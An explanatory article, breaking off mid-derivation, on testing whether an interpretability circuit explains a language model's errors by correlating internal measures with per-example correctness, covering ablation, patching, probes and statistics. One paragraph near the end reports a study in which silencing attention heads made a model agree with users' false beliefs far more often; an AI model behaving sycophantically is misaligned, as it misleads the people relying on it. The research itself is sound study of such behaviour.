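# Testing whether a mechanism explains a model's failures by correlating internal measures with correctness on individual examples

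## What it takes for a mechanism to explain a failure

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the computations inside a neural network produce its behaviour. Researchers look for the parts of a trained model, usually a language model, that carry out some task, such as comparing two numbers or working out which person a sentence refers to. They often then use the mechanism they have found to explain why the model gets the task wrong on some inputs.

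That second step needs its own evidence. One way to get it is to use an internal measure, a number that the network computes on each example and that represents how strongly the mechanism acted there. If the mechanism explains the failures, this number should differ between the examples the model gets right and those it gets wrong. The per-example correlation quantifies this difference as the correlation between the internal measure and whether the answer was correct, taken over many examples within one model.

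### A name-copying task and the parts that carry it out

A simple task shows what the parts are. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model that is tiny by today's standards, completes sentences that break off just before a name, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct next word is "Mary". A person could find it by listing the names, crossing out the one that occurs twice and giving the one that remains.

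The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit makes that token a more probable continuation. The margin is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the strongest wrong answer, here "Mary" minus "John". It is positive when the model answers correctly and negative when it doesn't. Over 100,000 sentences of this kind, Wang and colleagues found an average margin of 3.56, and the margin was positive 99.3% of the time.

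GPT-2 small has twelve layers. At each token position it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. The final vector at the last position is therefore that token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added, and the model converts it into logits. Apart from a rescaling step, the parts' contributions to the logits add up, so researchers can measure how much each part pushed the output towards "Mary" or "John".

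Those parts include the attention heads, twelve in each layer, which move information to one token position from earlier ones. A head compares a vector from the current position, the query, with a vector from each earlier position, the key. It turns the scores into attention weights that sum to one, uses them to take a weighted average of what the positions contain, and adds the result to the residual stream. Wang and colleagues found three heads, called Name Movers, that act at the last word of the sentence and put an average weight of 0.59 on the correct name. The more weight such a head puts on a name, the more it raises that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81 over 500 sentences.

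Researchers had often presented attention weights, which are easy to display, as explanations of a model's output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, showed that in recurrent networks the weights correlated only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights could give almost the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlation but replied that changing the weights separately from the network that computes them proves little, and that attention can be an explanation without being the only one. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, write that this dispute led researchers to move from looking at attention patterns to removing heads and measuring what changes.

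Removing a component in this way is called ablation. The simplest version sets the component's output to zero. But zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may depend on the component's usual level of activity, so Wang and colleagues replaced each output with its average over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. The average keeps the information that a name belongs there but not which name it is. Activation patching is more targeted. It copies an internal value from one run of the model into another. Suppose one sentence calls for "Mary" and a second calls for "Anna". If copying a single head's output from the first run into the second raises the logit of "Mary", that output carried the name.

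Wang and colleagues used a variant of patching that follows single paths between components to assemble a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that they proposed as the mechanism for this task. Some of the circuit's 26 heads detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before. Others carry that signal to the last position, where it steers the Name Movers away from "John" so that they copy the other name.

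Unlike these interventions, a probe does not change the model. It is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information, such as which of the two names is the answer, from the network's internal state. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that a successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that later layers use it.

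### Existence, reliance and failure

Researchers can use these tools to make three claims that are easy to confuse. The existence claim is that the network contains components that behave as the account of the mechanism describes. The reliance claim is that the model uses those components when it answers correctly. The failure claim is that differences in how the mechanism acts determine which examples the model gets wrong. Neither of the first two claims entails the failure claim, because a model could rely on a mechanism for every correct answer while most of its errors still came from other components.

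Wang and colleagues have good evidence that the mechanism exists. They computed what each Name Mover would write if it attended only to one name, and that name was among the five highest logits in more than 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. They also have evidence that the model relies on the mechanism. When they ablated every head outside the circuit, the average margin fell by only 0.46, so the circuit alone kept 87% of the full model's score.

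The evidence that the model relies on the circuit has known gaps. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the Name Movers together, the margin dropped by just 5%, because other heads took over the copying. With this kind of self-repair, ablating a component that the model normally uses may have little effect. A deliberate search also found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, with effects on the average margin differing by as much as 3.09. The account describes how the model gets the task right, and was never a test of why it gets the task wrong.

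The reason is that every one of the figures for reliance is an average over examples. Write *e* for the share of examples the model gets wrong. Any average then breaks up as follows:

average over all examples = (1 − *e*) × average over correct examples + *e* × average over errors

On the name task, the error rate *e* is 0.007, and the Name Movers' average attention weight on the right name is 0.59. If that weight were 0 in every error, the average over the correct examples would have to be 0.594. If it were 1 in every error, that average would be 0.587. Both round to 0.59, so the published average is consistent with a mechanism that fails completely on every error and with one that works perfectly on every error. An average ablation effect has the same problem. A task with more errors would make the average more sensitive to them, but learning how the mechanism behaves on errors would still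 require averaging the correct and incorrect examples separately.

Researchers usually have a good reason to pool results across examples. As Barez and colleagues explain, a search for the circuit behind a whole task scores each component on many inputs, then pools the scores to remove noise specific to particular examples. But pooling also removes the variation needed to explain why a model failed on one sentence and not another.

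*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports an example of this. It scored the published circuit for the name task separately on the model's successes and errors. The circuit recovered 0.956 of the full model's performance by a standard average score, and it gave the model's own answer on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right. But it reproduced the model's wrong answer on 15.2% of the prompts the model got wrong.

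Wang and colleagues ran one experiment that comes closer to the failure claim. Since their circuit depends on detecting which name has occurred twice, they reasoned that repeating the other name should confuse the model. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, the error rate rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the increase. This is evidence that a weakness in duplicate detection can cause errors. But the experiment only compares error rates between sets of sentences. The model still got more than three quarters of the altered sentences right, and the comparison gives no way to tell which ones it would get wrong. It also doesn't explain the errors on the original sentences, where "Mary" occurs only once.

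To support the claim that a mechanism explains a model's failures, a researcher has to compare failed examples with successful ones in the same set. Even a large difference between them can mislead, because the claim is about causes and the per-example correlation tests one of its consequences. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) found a pattern of internal activity that was about 56 times stronger on the name-task prompts GPT-2 small failed. But when they removed it from the 45 prompts that triggered it, accuracy on those prompts fell from 6.7% to 4.4%.

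### Three accounts of the same error

Suppose the model has answered "John". At least three things could have gone wrong inside it, and a deliberately crude formula keeps them apart:

margin = *g* × *u* − *c*

Here *u* is the strength of the mechanism's signal for the right name, *g* is the share of that signal that the later layers carry through to the output, and *c* is the push that the rest of the network gives to the strongest wrong answer. On a typical sentence that the model gets right, the values might be *u* = 5, *g* = 1 and *c* = 1.5, which gives a margin of 3.5, close to the average on this task. The margin falls to −0.5 if *u* drops to 1, *g* drops to 0.2 or *c* rises to 5.5, with the other two values unchanged. The three errors can't be told apart from the output, because even the margin is the same.

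Cutting *u* gives the explanation that the mechanism was too weak. The Name Movers put, say, a fifth of their attention on "Mary" where they usually put more than half, and too little information about the name reached the last position. This explanation makes the most direct prediction about the per-example correlation, which is that the internal measure should be lower on errors than on correct answers. A probe on the heads' output should also recover the right answer less reliably on failed examples, and strengthening the signal should correct some of them. People tend to assume this explanation when they cite a known mechanism to explain a failure.

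In a failure caused by interference, the Name Movers worked as usual, but another component promoted "John" more strongly than usual and outweighed them. The measure taken on the Name Movers should then look normal on errors, while the corresponding measure on the competing component should be higher. Testing this requires finding the competitor first, because a researcher who measures only the known mechanism can see that it looks normal but not what outweighed it. Once the competitor is known, suppressing it should turn errors into correct answers, and strengthening the original mechanism may do much less.

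The remaining possibility is that the mechanism produced the right answer at its usual strength and no competitor was unusually strong, but later layers failed to carry the answer to the output. The measure should again look normal on errors, and a probe on the residual stream just after the mechanism should decode the right answer from failed examples about as well as from successful ones. The probe has to decode that "Mary" is the answer, not just the name "Mary". Both names are in the text, so the name itself can be decoded in many places whatever the mechanism does. Success with this probe doesn't rule out interference, since the right signal is present in that case too, but under interference the competitor's measure would be higher.

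*Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) compares two such accounts of a real failure. In the memory task it studies, the model sees a string of letters and reports, for each, whether it matches the letter a fixed number of positions back. Models make most of their mistakes when the matching letter sits one position off. On the precision account, attention spreads onto the neighbouring letters, so the model picks up the wrong one. On the interference account, attention lands on the right letter, but the content of the other letters then corrupts the decision. Both accounts fit the earlier finding that attention, averaged over trials, peaks at the right letter and puts some weight on its neighbours. Their predictions differ only on the trials the model gets wrong, where attention should be off target under the precision account and on target under the interference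 account. The repairs would also differ, since the first account calls for sharper attention and the second for removing the competing letters' content.

Gong's study also shows that whether a mechanism appears intact depends on the choice of measure. Among the matches that the models missed although attention was on the right letter, Gong separated those where the heads' output already pointed to the wrong answer from those where it pointed to the right answer and later layers lost it. Judged by attention weights alone, the heads would have looked normal in both groups, even though their output was wrong in the first. Attention weights describe only the input side of a head's work, so a head with normal weights can still write the wrong output. A claim that the mechanism was intact therefore covers only the quantity measured, at one point along the path from the text to the answer.

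## Computing the correlation between an internal measure and correctness

To compute the per-example correlation, a researcher records the internal measure for each example, along with a 1 if the model answered correctly and a 0 if it didn't. The calculation is simple, but it is harder to choose what to measure and to work out whether a correlation near zero, or well above it, reflects the mechanism or only the set of examples.

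### The calculation step by step

Before testing for a correlation, the researcher should use separate data to settle which component to measure, at which token position, and how to reduce its activity to a single number. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) studied language models that can solve "44 + 22 =" but often fail when the same sum appears in words. They found the neurons that contributed most to the answers to sums in digits and kept the top 1%. They then measured how strongly those neurons acted on sums written in English, Spanish and Italian words. If they had instead picked the neurons that best separated right from wrong answers on the worded sums, they would have found some correlation even if the mechanism didn't explain the failures.

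Next the researcher runs the model on the test examples and records, from the same run, the internal measure for each example and whether the answer was correct. De Varda and colleagues had each model always choose its most probable next token. This removes some noise, because a model that samples its answers can get the same example right on one run and wrong on the next.

Some tasks also need a rule for what counts as the model's answer. In the letter-memory task that Gong studied, the model outputs a degree of preference for "match" over "no match", and a threshold converts this into one answer or the other. Gong chose the threshold using 200 separate sequences and applied it unchanged to 1,000 test sequences, so the threshold was not fitted to the trials whose errors were being counted.

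The point-biserial correlation is then

*r* = ((*M*₁ − *M*₀) / *s*) × √(*p* × (1 − *p*))

where *M*₁ is the average of the measure on correct answers, *M*₀ is its average on errors, *s* is its standard deviation over all the examples together, and *p* is the share of correct answers. This is the ordinary Pearson correlation for the case where one variable takes only the values 0 and 1.

Suppose an attention head puts an average weight of 0.62 on the right name when the model is correct and 0.50 when it is wrong, with a standard deviation of 0.20, and the model gets 90% of the examples right. The difference of 0.12 is 0.6 standard deviations. Multiplying 0.6 by the square root of 0.9 × 0.1, which is 0.3, gives a correlation of *r* = 0.18. If the model gets only half of the examples right, the square root becomes 0.5 and *r* rises to 0.30, even though the two averages and the standard deviation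 are the same.

An estimate of *r* needs a confidence interval. The usual method converts *r* to *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(*n* − 3) for *n* examples. The researcher adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors to get a 95% interval for *z*, then converts its ends back to *r*. With 1,000 examples, an *r* of 0.18 has a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.24. With 100 examples, the interval runs from −0.02 to 0.36, so the same estimate is a null correlation, meaning one that is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

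This method assumes two normally distributed variables, so it is only approximate for a right-or-wrong outcome, and the approximation is rough when errors are rare. The bootstrap avoids the assumption. It draws a new sample of the same size from the examples, with replacement, recomputes *r*, and repeats this thousands of times. The interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. Gong used 2,000 resamples for the intervals on the effects of interventions, and resampled whole sequences instead of single letters. Whole sequences are the right unit when several trials come from one sequence, because those trials are not independent. For the same reason, prompts that share a template are best resampled as a group.

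### Choosing the measure

Attention weights are the easiest measure to record. Mąka, Semerci and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Attention Heads for Pronoun Disambiguation in Context-aware Machine Translation Models*, used them to study how translation models choose a pronoun. The German word for "it" depends on the noun that "it" refers to, which may be in an earlier sentence. For each attention head, they recorded the attention from the pronoun to that noun, taking the highest value when the noun was split into several tokens. They then computed the point-biserial correlation between this weight and whether the model ranked the correct translation above versions with the wrong pronoun.

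A raw attention weight can be low because the head sends most of its attention to some uninformative token. Gong therefore tested whether the line with the right letter received at least as much attention from the five most important heads as the line before or after it. This relative measure fails if the heads attend to none of the three lines, and Gong left one model out of the attention analysis for that reason. Both the raw weight and the relative measure capture only where a head attends.

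A head's direct contribution to the logits is the amount by which its own output raises the right answer's logit relative to the wrong one's. It excludes the head's effects through other components. In the name-copying task, the heads that detect the repeated name influence the answer through the Name Movers, so their direct contribution could be close to zero even though the answer depends on them.

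Attribution scores include these indirect effects. de Varda and colleagues paired each sum with a version in which plus and minus change places, such as "44 − 22 =". They defined a preference score as the log-probability of the model's answer to the original minus the log-probability of its answer to the altered version, and rescaled it to run from 0 on the altered prompt to 1 on the original. A neuron's attribution score is then

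(activation on the original − activation on the altered version) × gradient of the preference score

The gradient measures how much the preference score changes when the neuron's activation changes slightly, so the product approximates the effect of patching the neuron's original activation into the altered run. Adding up the scores of all the neurons in the circuit for sums in digits gives the example's loading, which measures how much that circuit contributed. de Varda and colleagues used the model's own answers in the preference score, whether right or wrong. If they had used the correct answer instead, the scores would have picked out neurons that could produce it, even on examples where the model was doing something else.

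A probe's output can also serve as the measure, but its interpretation depends on what researchers trained the probe to predict. Gong trained probes to predict a fact about the input, namely whether the repeated letter was in the right position or a nearby one, while de Varda and colleagues trained them to predict directly whether the model would answer correctly. The output of this second kind of probe can correlate strongly with correctness but provide little evidence about any particular mechanism, because the probe may use anything in the internal state that is associated with success. It is most useful as a benchmark, since it gives a rough idea of how much of the model's success a researcher could predict from its internal state.

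When the model writes a long answer, the researcher also has to reduce the values at many token positions to one number. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) studies a feature (a direction in the network's internal activity) that becomes active when a model starts to reason step by step. The paper uses the feature's highest value over the first 20 steps of generation. An average over the whole answer would give a different measure, because the feature peaks early and then fades.

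### Correctness or margin

The outcome can be correctness or the margin. Correctness keeps only the sign of the margin, so it distinguishes an answer that was barely right from one that was barely wrong, but not from one that was right by a wide margin.

Reducing the margin to correct or incorrect loses information. If the measure and the margin follow a joint normal distribution, the measure's correlation with correctness is its correlation with the margin multiplied by about 0.80 when the model gets half of the examples right, and by about 0.59 when it gets 90% right. A correlation of 0.40 with the margin therefore becomes 0.32 in the first case and 0.23 in the second. When the model makes few errors, the margin may be the only outcome that gives a usable answer.

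A correlation with the margin can come entirely from examples the model gets right. A head that raises the margin from 3 to 5 on easy sentences makes the model more confident without changing any answers. The failure claim is about wrong answers, so a researcher who uses the margin should check that the correlation holds for margins near zero, where a small change would flip the answer.

### How a real relation can look like none

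The multipliers 0.80 and 0.59 are also the highest correlations that a normally distributed measure can have with correctness at those levels of accuracy. To see why, imagine a perfect measure, one on which every correct answer scores higher than every error. If its standard deviation is 1, the two group averages differ by *h* / (*p*(1 − *p*)), where *h* is the height of the normal curve at the cut between errors and correct answers. Multiplying by √(*p*(1 − *p*)) gives

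highest possible *r* = *h* / √(*p*(1 − *p*))

which is the formula that *Point-biserial Correlations and Item Fits*, a note on test scoring, gives for exam questions. A correlation of 1 would require a measure that itself took only two values. *Maximal correlation between normal and dichotomous variables* (1986) argues that researchers should judge an observed correlation against this limit instead of against 1. The worked example's 0.18 is about 31% of the limit at 90% accuracy, and its 0.30 is about 38% of the limit at 50%.

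Correlations for imperfect measures shrink in the same way. *When Effect Sizes Disagree* (McGrath and Meyer, 2006) compares *r* with Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. Unlike *d*, *r* depends on how many examples fall in each group, and it shrinks as the split becomes more uneven. The table holds *d* at 0.8, which is large by the usual conventions, across four levels of accuracy. The last two columns give the approximate number of examples needed for an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, and how many of those would be errors.

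| Share correct | *r* when *d* = 0.8 | Highest possible *r* | Examples needed | Errors among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.37 | 0.80 | 55 | 27 |
| 75% | 0.33 | 0.73 | 70 | 18 |
| 90% | 0.23 | 0.59 | 140 | 14 |
| 98% | 0.11 | 0.35 | 640 | 13 |

When errors are rare, the number of errors matters much more than the number of examples. GPT-2 small gets 0.7% of the original name-copying sentences wrong, so a thousand sentences yield about seven errors, too few to detect even this large difference reliably. The same problem arises when correct answers are rare. In the study by de Varda and colleagues, many of the models solved few of the Italian sums, and the main conclusions came from combinations of model and language with at least 30 correct answers.

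Conventional labels for the size of a correlation can mislead for the same reason. *General formulae for transforming Pearson's r to the scale of Cohen's d* (Metsämuuronen, 2026) reports that *r* = 0.25 corresponds to *d* = 0.52 when the groups are equal in size, but to *d* = 1.18 when they split 95 to 5. In the second case, a correlation that might be dismissed as weak reflects a very large difference between errors and correct answers.

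The measure can also have too little range. If a researcher tests only tidy prompts on which a head always attends strongly, the measure has little variation to correlate with the errors. Halving a measure's standard deviation, while leaving its effect per unit unchanged, reduces a correlation of 0.30 to about 0.16. In an extreme case, the reasoning feature studied by He and colleagues was almost never active when the model answered maths questions directly. It averaged 0.00 on correct answers and 0.02 on errors, so a correlation close to zero was nearly inevitable.

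Noise in the measure also pulls *r* towards zero. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variance that reflects real differences between examples, and the observed correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of the reliability. With a reliability of 0.25, a true correlation of 0.40 appears as 0.20. An attention weight is read from the network without error, though it may be a poor proxy for what the researcher cares about. Approximate causal effects are noisier. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) computed the effect of each connection in GPT-2 small on one input at a time. The standard deviation of the exact effect across inputs was often close to half its average, but with a fast gradient-based approximation it often exceeded the average.

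Méloux and colleagues want to find one circuit that holds for a whole task, so they treat both real variation between inputs and variation added by the approximation as problems. The per-example correlation depends on the real variation, so only the variation added by the approximation is noise.

To estimate the reliability of an attribution score, a researcher can compute it twice for each example, with two different altered prompts, and correlate the results. Averaging the scores from several prompts increases reliability. If each score has a reliability of 0.25, the average of four has a reliability of 0.57, and the true correlation of 0.40 would appear as 0.30. de Varda and colleagues addressed the approximation more directly by repeating their analysis with real patching.

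Even a perfectly reliable measure can have zero correlation with correctness if the relation is curved, because *r* measures only how well a straight line fits. Suppose accuracy is 60% when a head attends weakly, 90% when it attends moderately and 60% when it attends very strongly. The correlation could be zero even though the measure predicts errors well. Such a curve will show up if the examples are sorted by the measure and split into ten equal groups, and the accuracy of each group is plotted. The plot also shows thresholds, below which most errors occur and above which further increases in the measure make no difference.

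The sample may also be too small. When the true correlation is zero, the 95% interval extends about 0.20 to each side with 100 examples and about 0.06 with 1,000. With only 100 examples, a correlation of the size in the worked example would usually go undetected.

### How a correlation can arise without the mechanism

Researchers who test every head in a model will find some that correlate with correctness by chance. Mąka and colleagues examined five kinds of attention link, such as the one from pronoun to noun, in every head that could carry them. This makes 240 correlations for their smaller model, which has 6 layers of 8 heads in each of three attention modules, and 960 for the larger one, which has 12 layers of 16 heads. Even if no head were related to correctness, about 12 correlations in the smaller model and 48 in the larger one would pass a 5% significance test. They also changed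 the heads' attention and measured the effect on accuracy, so they did not rely on the correlations alone.

Testing many heads can also produce a seemingly meaningful correlation by chance. GPT-2 small has 144 heads. If none were related to correctness and their correlations were independent, the strongest correlation across 200 examples would typically be about 0.20, which could pass for a real finding if a researcher reported it alone.

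The Holm correction guards against this. It compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until one fails. de Varda and colleagues used it when they tested 16 pairs of formats. For 144 heads, the strongest correlation would have to exceed about 0.25 with 200 examples, or 0.11 with 1,000. Since heads in the same model often behave alike, this can be stricter than necessary. A permutation test accounts for that similarity. The researcher shuffles the correctness labels many times, records the strongest correlation in any head each time, and counts how often it is at least as strong as the real one. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of open problems, suggests that statisticians could work on multiple-testing methods for circuits, where researchers may screen thousands of neurons.

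The same problem arises less visibly when a researcher chooses the head and tests it on the same examples, because the final report contains only one correlation and seems to need no correction. Choosing the head on one half of the data and testing it on the other avoids this. But the choice may be unstable. When Méloux and colleagues resampled the data and searched for the circuit again, two of the resulting circuits shared, on average, only 56% of the connections that appeared in either. A researcher making a claim about "the circuit" should therefore repeat the search within the bootstrap, because an interval that treats one version of the circuit as given omits this uncertainty and will be too narrow.

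Differences in difficulty between examples can produce a correlation that collecting more data won't remove. For example, half of a test set might consist of short sentences, on which the head's average weight is 0.7 and accuracy is 95%, and the other half of long ones, on which the weight is 0.5 and accuracy is 55%. Suppose that within each half the weight has a standard deviation of 0.15 and is unrelated to correctness. The correlation over the whole set is still 0.26, because sentence length affects both the weight and correctness.

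This could easily happen in Gong's task. Among trials that the models answered correctly, the important heads attended to the right position in about 90% of matches but only about 25% of non-matches, because the heads attend to the current letter and on non-matches that position holds a different one. A correlation over both kinds of trial would depend heavily on which kind the model answered correctly more often, but Gong analysed them separately.

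A measure computed from the model's output can correlate with correctness by arithmetic alone. The margin is the sum of the components' direct contributions. If one component supplies a share *v* of the variance in the margin and is independent of the rest, its correlation with the margin is √*v*. Such a component has a correlation of 0.10 if it supplies 1% of the variance, and 0.50 if it supplies a quarter. These correlations reflect how the model adds up its answer and are not evidence that the failures begin in that component. Attribution scores carry a related risk, because researchers derive them from the model's preference between two answers, and that preference tends to be stronger on examples the model gets right. One safeguard is to compute the same score for a random set of components. De Varda and colleagues did this in their patching experiment, choosing as many random neurons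 in each layer as the circuit had there.

### AUC and regression with controls

The AUC does not depend on the model's accuracy. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct example scores higher on the measure than a randomly chosen error. To compute it, a researcher compares every correct example with every error and calculates the share of pairs in which the correct example scores higher, counting each tie as half. A value of 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect separation, and a value below 0.5 means errors tend to score higher.

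In the worked example, *r* was 0.18 at 90% accuracy and 0.30 at 50%, but the AUC is about 0.67 in both cases if the measure is normally distributed within each group. In the table above, the AUC is 0.71 in every row. The AUC also depends only on the order of the scores, which makes measures with different units comparable. Gong used it to compare a probe's output with the model's own preference for "match".

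The AUC is still imprecise when errors are rare. An AUC of 0.67 has a 95% interval of about ±0.07 with 100 correct answers and 100 errors, and about ±0.12 with 180 correct answers and 20 errors. The AUC can also fail to detect a relation that rises and then falls, since it can be 0.5 in that case, just as *r* can be zero.

McGrath and Meyer conclude that neither kind of statistic is better in general. When the measure is used to predict failures, their rarity is part of the difficulty, and *r* takes it into account. The AUC or *d* is more suitable for testing whether a mechanism behaves differently on errors, particularly when comparing tasks of different difficulty. Another solution is to equalise accuracy. In one analysis, de Varda and colleagues generated 20,000 sums and drew 1,600 correct and 400 incorrect ones in each format, so that differences in *r* between formats could not come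 from differences in accuracy.

Logistic regression can separate the measure from other things that go with success. It models the probability *P* of a correct answer as

ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × measure + *b*₂ × length + *b*₃ × confidence

The coefficient *b*₁ shows how the log-odds of a correct answer change with the measure among examples of equal length and confidence. In the worked example, without controls, the odds of a correct answer rise by a factor of about 1.8 for each standard deviation increase in the measure. In the artificial example of short and long sentences, controlling for length would reduce *b*₁ to about zero.

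de Varda and colleagues ran a linear version of this regression with four controls: the two probes for correctness, the average log-probability of the model's own answer, and the entropy of its next-token probabilities, which is high when the model is uncertain. They wanted to know whether the loading predicts anything that simpler signals miss, and these are the right controls for that.

For the failure claim, controlling for confidence is harder to interpret than controlling for length. Length can affect both the mechanism and the answer, so the researcher should hold it constant. But confidence comes after the mechanism. If a weak mechanism leaves the model unsure, and the model then answers wrongly, confidence is part of the path from the mechanism to the error, and controlling for it removes some of the effect under study. If the coefficient disappears once confidence is added to the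 regression, the measure may be only a proxy for confidence, or the mechanism may affect the answer through confidence. The regression can't show which explanation is right, so it is best to report the coefficient with and without the control.

### Showing that a correlation is small

A non-significant correlation can mean that the relation is negligible or that the data are too few or too noisy to reveal it, and the *p*-value does not distinguish between these cases. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) calls treating such a result as proof of no relation one of the most widespread errors in the scientific literature.

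An equivalence test can show that a correlation is smaller than some stated size, though no test can show that it is exactly zero. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the standard procedure, two one-sided tests. The researcher states in advance the smallest correlation that would matter, say 0.15, then tests the hypothesis that the true correlation is 0.15 or more and the hypothesis that it is −0.15 or less. If the researcher can reject both at the 5% level, the true correlation probably lies between those bounds. An equivalent check is whether the 90% confidence interval falls entirely within the bounds.

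He et al. measured the correlation between their reasoning feature and correctness on 200 maths questions. It was −0.02 when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning (90% interval about −0.14 to 0.10) and −0.06 when the prompt asked for a direct answer (about −0.18 to 0.06). Neither correlation is significant. With bounds of ±0.15, the first result supports the claim that any correlation is small, because its whole interval lies within the bounds. The second is inconclusive because its interval extends below −0.15.

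The bounds need a justification. Tomek and colleagues give an example from physiology. A drug halves the force of a muscle, and a researcher suspects that acid in the muscle is the cause. Earlier work suggests that this much loss would require a change of about 0.3 pH units. If the measured change lies within ±0.1, acidity is not a sufficient explanation. Similarly, an experiment that weakened a head's attention might show that the attention weight has to fall by 0.3 before errors become common. If the natural difference in weight between errors and correct answers is reliably below 0.1, weak attention in that head can't explain most of the errors.

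A study that rechecks an earlier finding can take the bound from the earlier study. *Effects of tDCS on the attentional blink revisited*, a replication in psychology, set its bound at the correlation that the original study had only a 33% chance of detecting. For an original study with 200 examples, that would be a correlation of about 0.11.

The same bound on *r* also corresponds to different values of *d* at different levels of accuracy. At 50% accuracy, *r* = 0.10 corresponds to *d* = 0.20. At 98% it corresponds to *d* = 0.72, so a large difference could pass as negligible in an equivalence test with bounds of ±0.10 on *r*. Setting the bound on *d* or the AUC is safer when errors are rare.

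Narrower bounds require more examples. If the true correlation is zero, a researcher needs about 210 examples for an 80% chance of showing that it lies within ±0.20, about 850 for ±0.10 and about 3,400 for ±0.05. *Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients* discusses simulations in which the standard test's actual error rate differs from its stated rate when the sample is small and the bounds are narrow.

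## What a missing correlation does and does not show

A correlation close to zero does not by itself show that the mechanism has nothing to do with the failures, or that the model doesn't use it. This is true even if the measure is reliable, the sample contains enough errors, and an equivalence test confirms that the correlation is close to zero, because a component can be necessary for correct answers without being any more active on them than on wrong ones.

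### Mechanisms that matter but do not track success

The simplest case is a mechanism that acts equally strongly on every example. In the formula margin = *g* × *u* − *c*, suppose the signal *u* is always 5, *g* is 1, and the push towards the wrong answer, *c*, varies between 0 and 6. The model fails whenever *c* exceeds 5. The signal can't correlate with correctness because it never varies, but without it the margin would be −*c* and the model would get almost everything wrong. Raising *u* to 6.5 would correct every error.

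Harder examples may also activate a mechanism more strongly, which can hide its effect, just as a good drug can look useless when it goes mostly to the sickest patients. Suppose a distractor subtracts 1.5 logits from the right answer on each of four easy sentences and 3.5 on each of four hard ones. A head adds 1, 2, 2 and 2 logits on the easy sentences and 3, 3, 3 and 4 on the hard ones. The model fails on the easy sentence where the head adds 1 and on the three hard sentences where it adds 3. The head's average contribution is 2.5 logits on both the errors and the correct answers, so the correlation is zero. But among sentences of equal difficulty, the model fails where the head adds least. Differences in difficulty can therefore hide a relation as well as create one, and the researcher would find this one only by comparing sentences of equal difficulty.

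Third, the researcher may have measured where a head attends when the important difference is in what it passes on. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. In Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, silencing 13 attention heads raised the rate of sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging factual statements moved only from 69% to 70%. These heads clearly affect sycophancy, yet the most important of them attended to much the same positions, mainly punctuation and fixed words of the prompt, whether the user's belief was right or wrong. The content they read from those positions differed. Pandey compared two kinds of prompt, not the model's successes and failures, but attention weights that vary so little would be just as uninformative in a per-example correlation.

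Other components can also compensate for a weak one. In the made-up example below, a head and a backup raise the right answer's logit, and a distractor lowers it.

| Example | Head | Backup | Distractor | Margin | Margin without the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | 0 | −1 | +2 | −1 |
| 2 | +2 | +1 | −5 | −2 | −4 |
| 3 | +1 | +2 | −5 | −2 | −3 |
| 4 | 0 | +3 | −1 | +2 | +2 |

The model fails on examples 2 and 3. The head adds an average of 1.5 logits to the margin on the failures and the same on the successes, so its contribution has zero correlation with correctness. But removing the head alone makes example 1 fail too, which cuts accuracy from 50% to 25%, and removing the backup as well makes all four examples fail. The distractor subtracts 5 logits on each failure and 1 on each success, so the amount it subtracts has a correlation of −1 with correctness. Removing the distractor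 gives a margin of 3 on every example.

The null correlation for the head is a good guide to why the model fails here, because the head and backup together always supply 3 logits and the errors occur where the distractor outweighs that total. The only mistake would be to infer that the model doesn't rely on the head. Adding the backup to a regression wouldn't correct that mistake, because examples with the same contribution from the backup also have the same contribution from the head.

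### Self-repair in language models

In this case, the backup responds to the prompt and not to the head, so ablating the head shows that the model uses it. If the backup depended on the head's output and supplied whatever was missing, removing the head would raise the backup's contribution from 0 to 3 on example 1, and the answer would stay correct. Neither the correlation nor removing only the head would then show that the model uses the head.

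Wang and colleagues had seen something like this when other heads took over from the Name Movers. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found it in a much larger model with 7 billion parameters. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts, and measured how much each later layer raised the logit of the model's preferred answer before and after the replacement. In the examples they examined closely, a later attention layer raised it more after the replacement. Some later MLP layers, which process each token position separately, normally lower that logit, and these lowered it less. In the middle of the network, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logits.

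McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to show how an effect can vanish altogether. Let a component's value *x* normally equal the input *u*, and let the output be

*y* = *x* + *f*(*x*, *u*)

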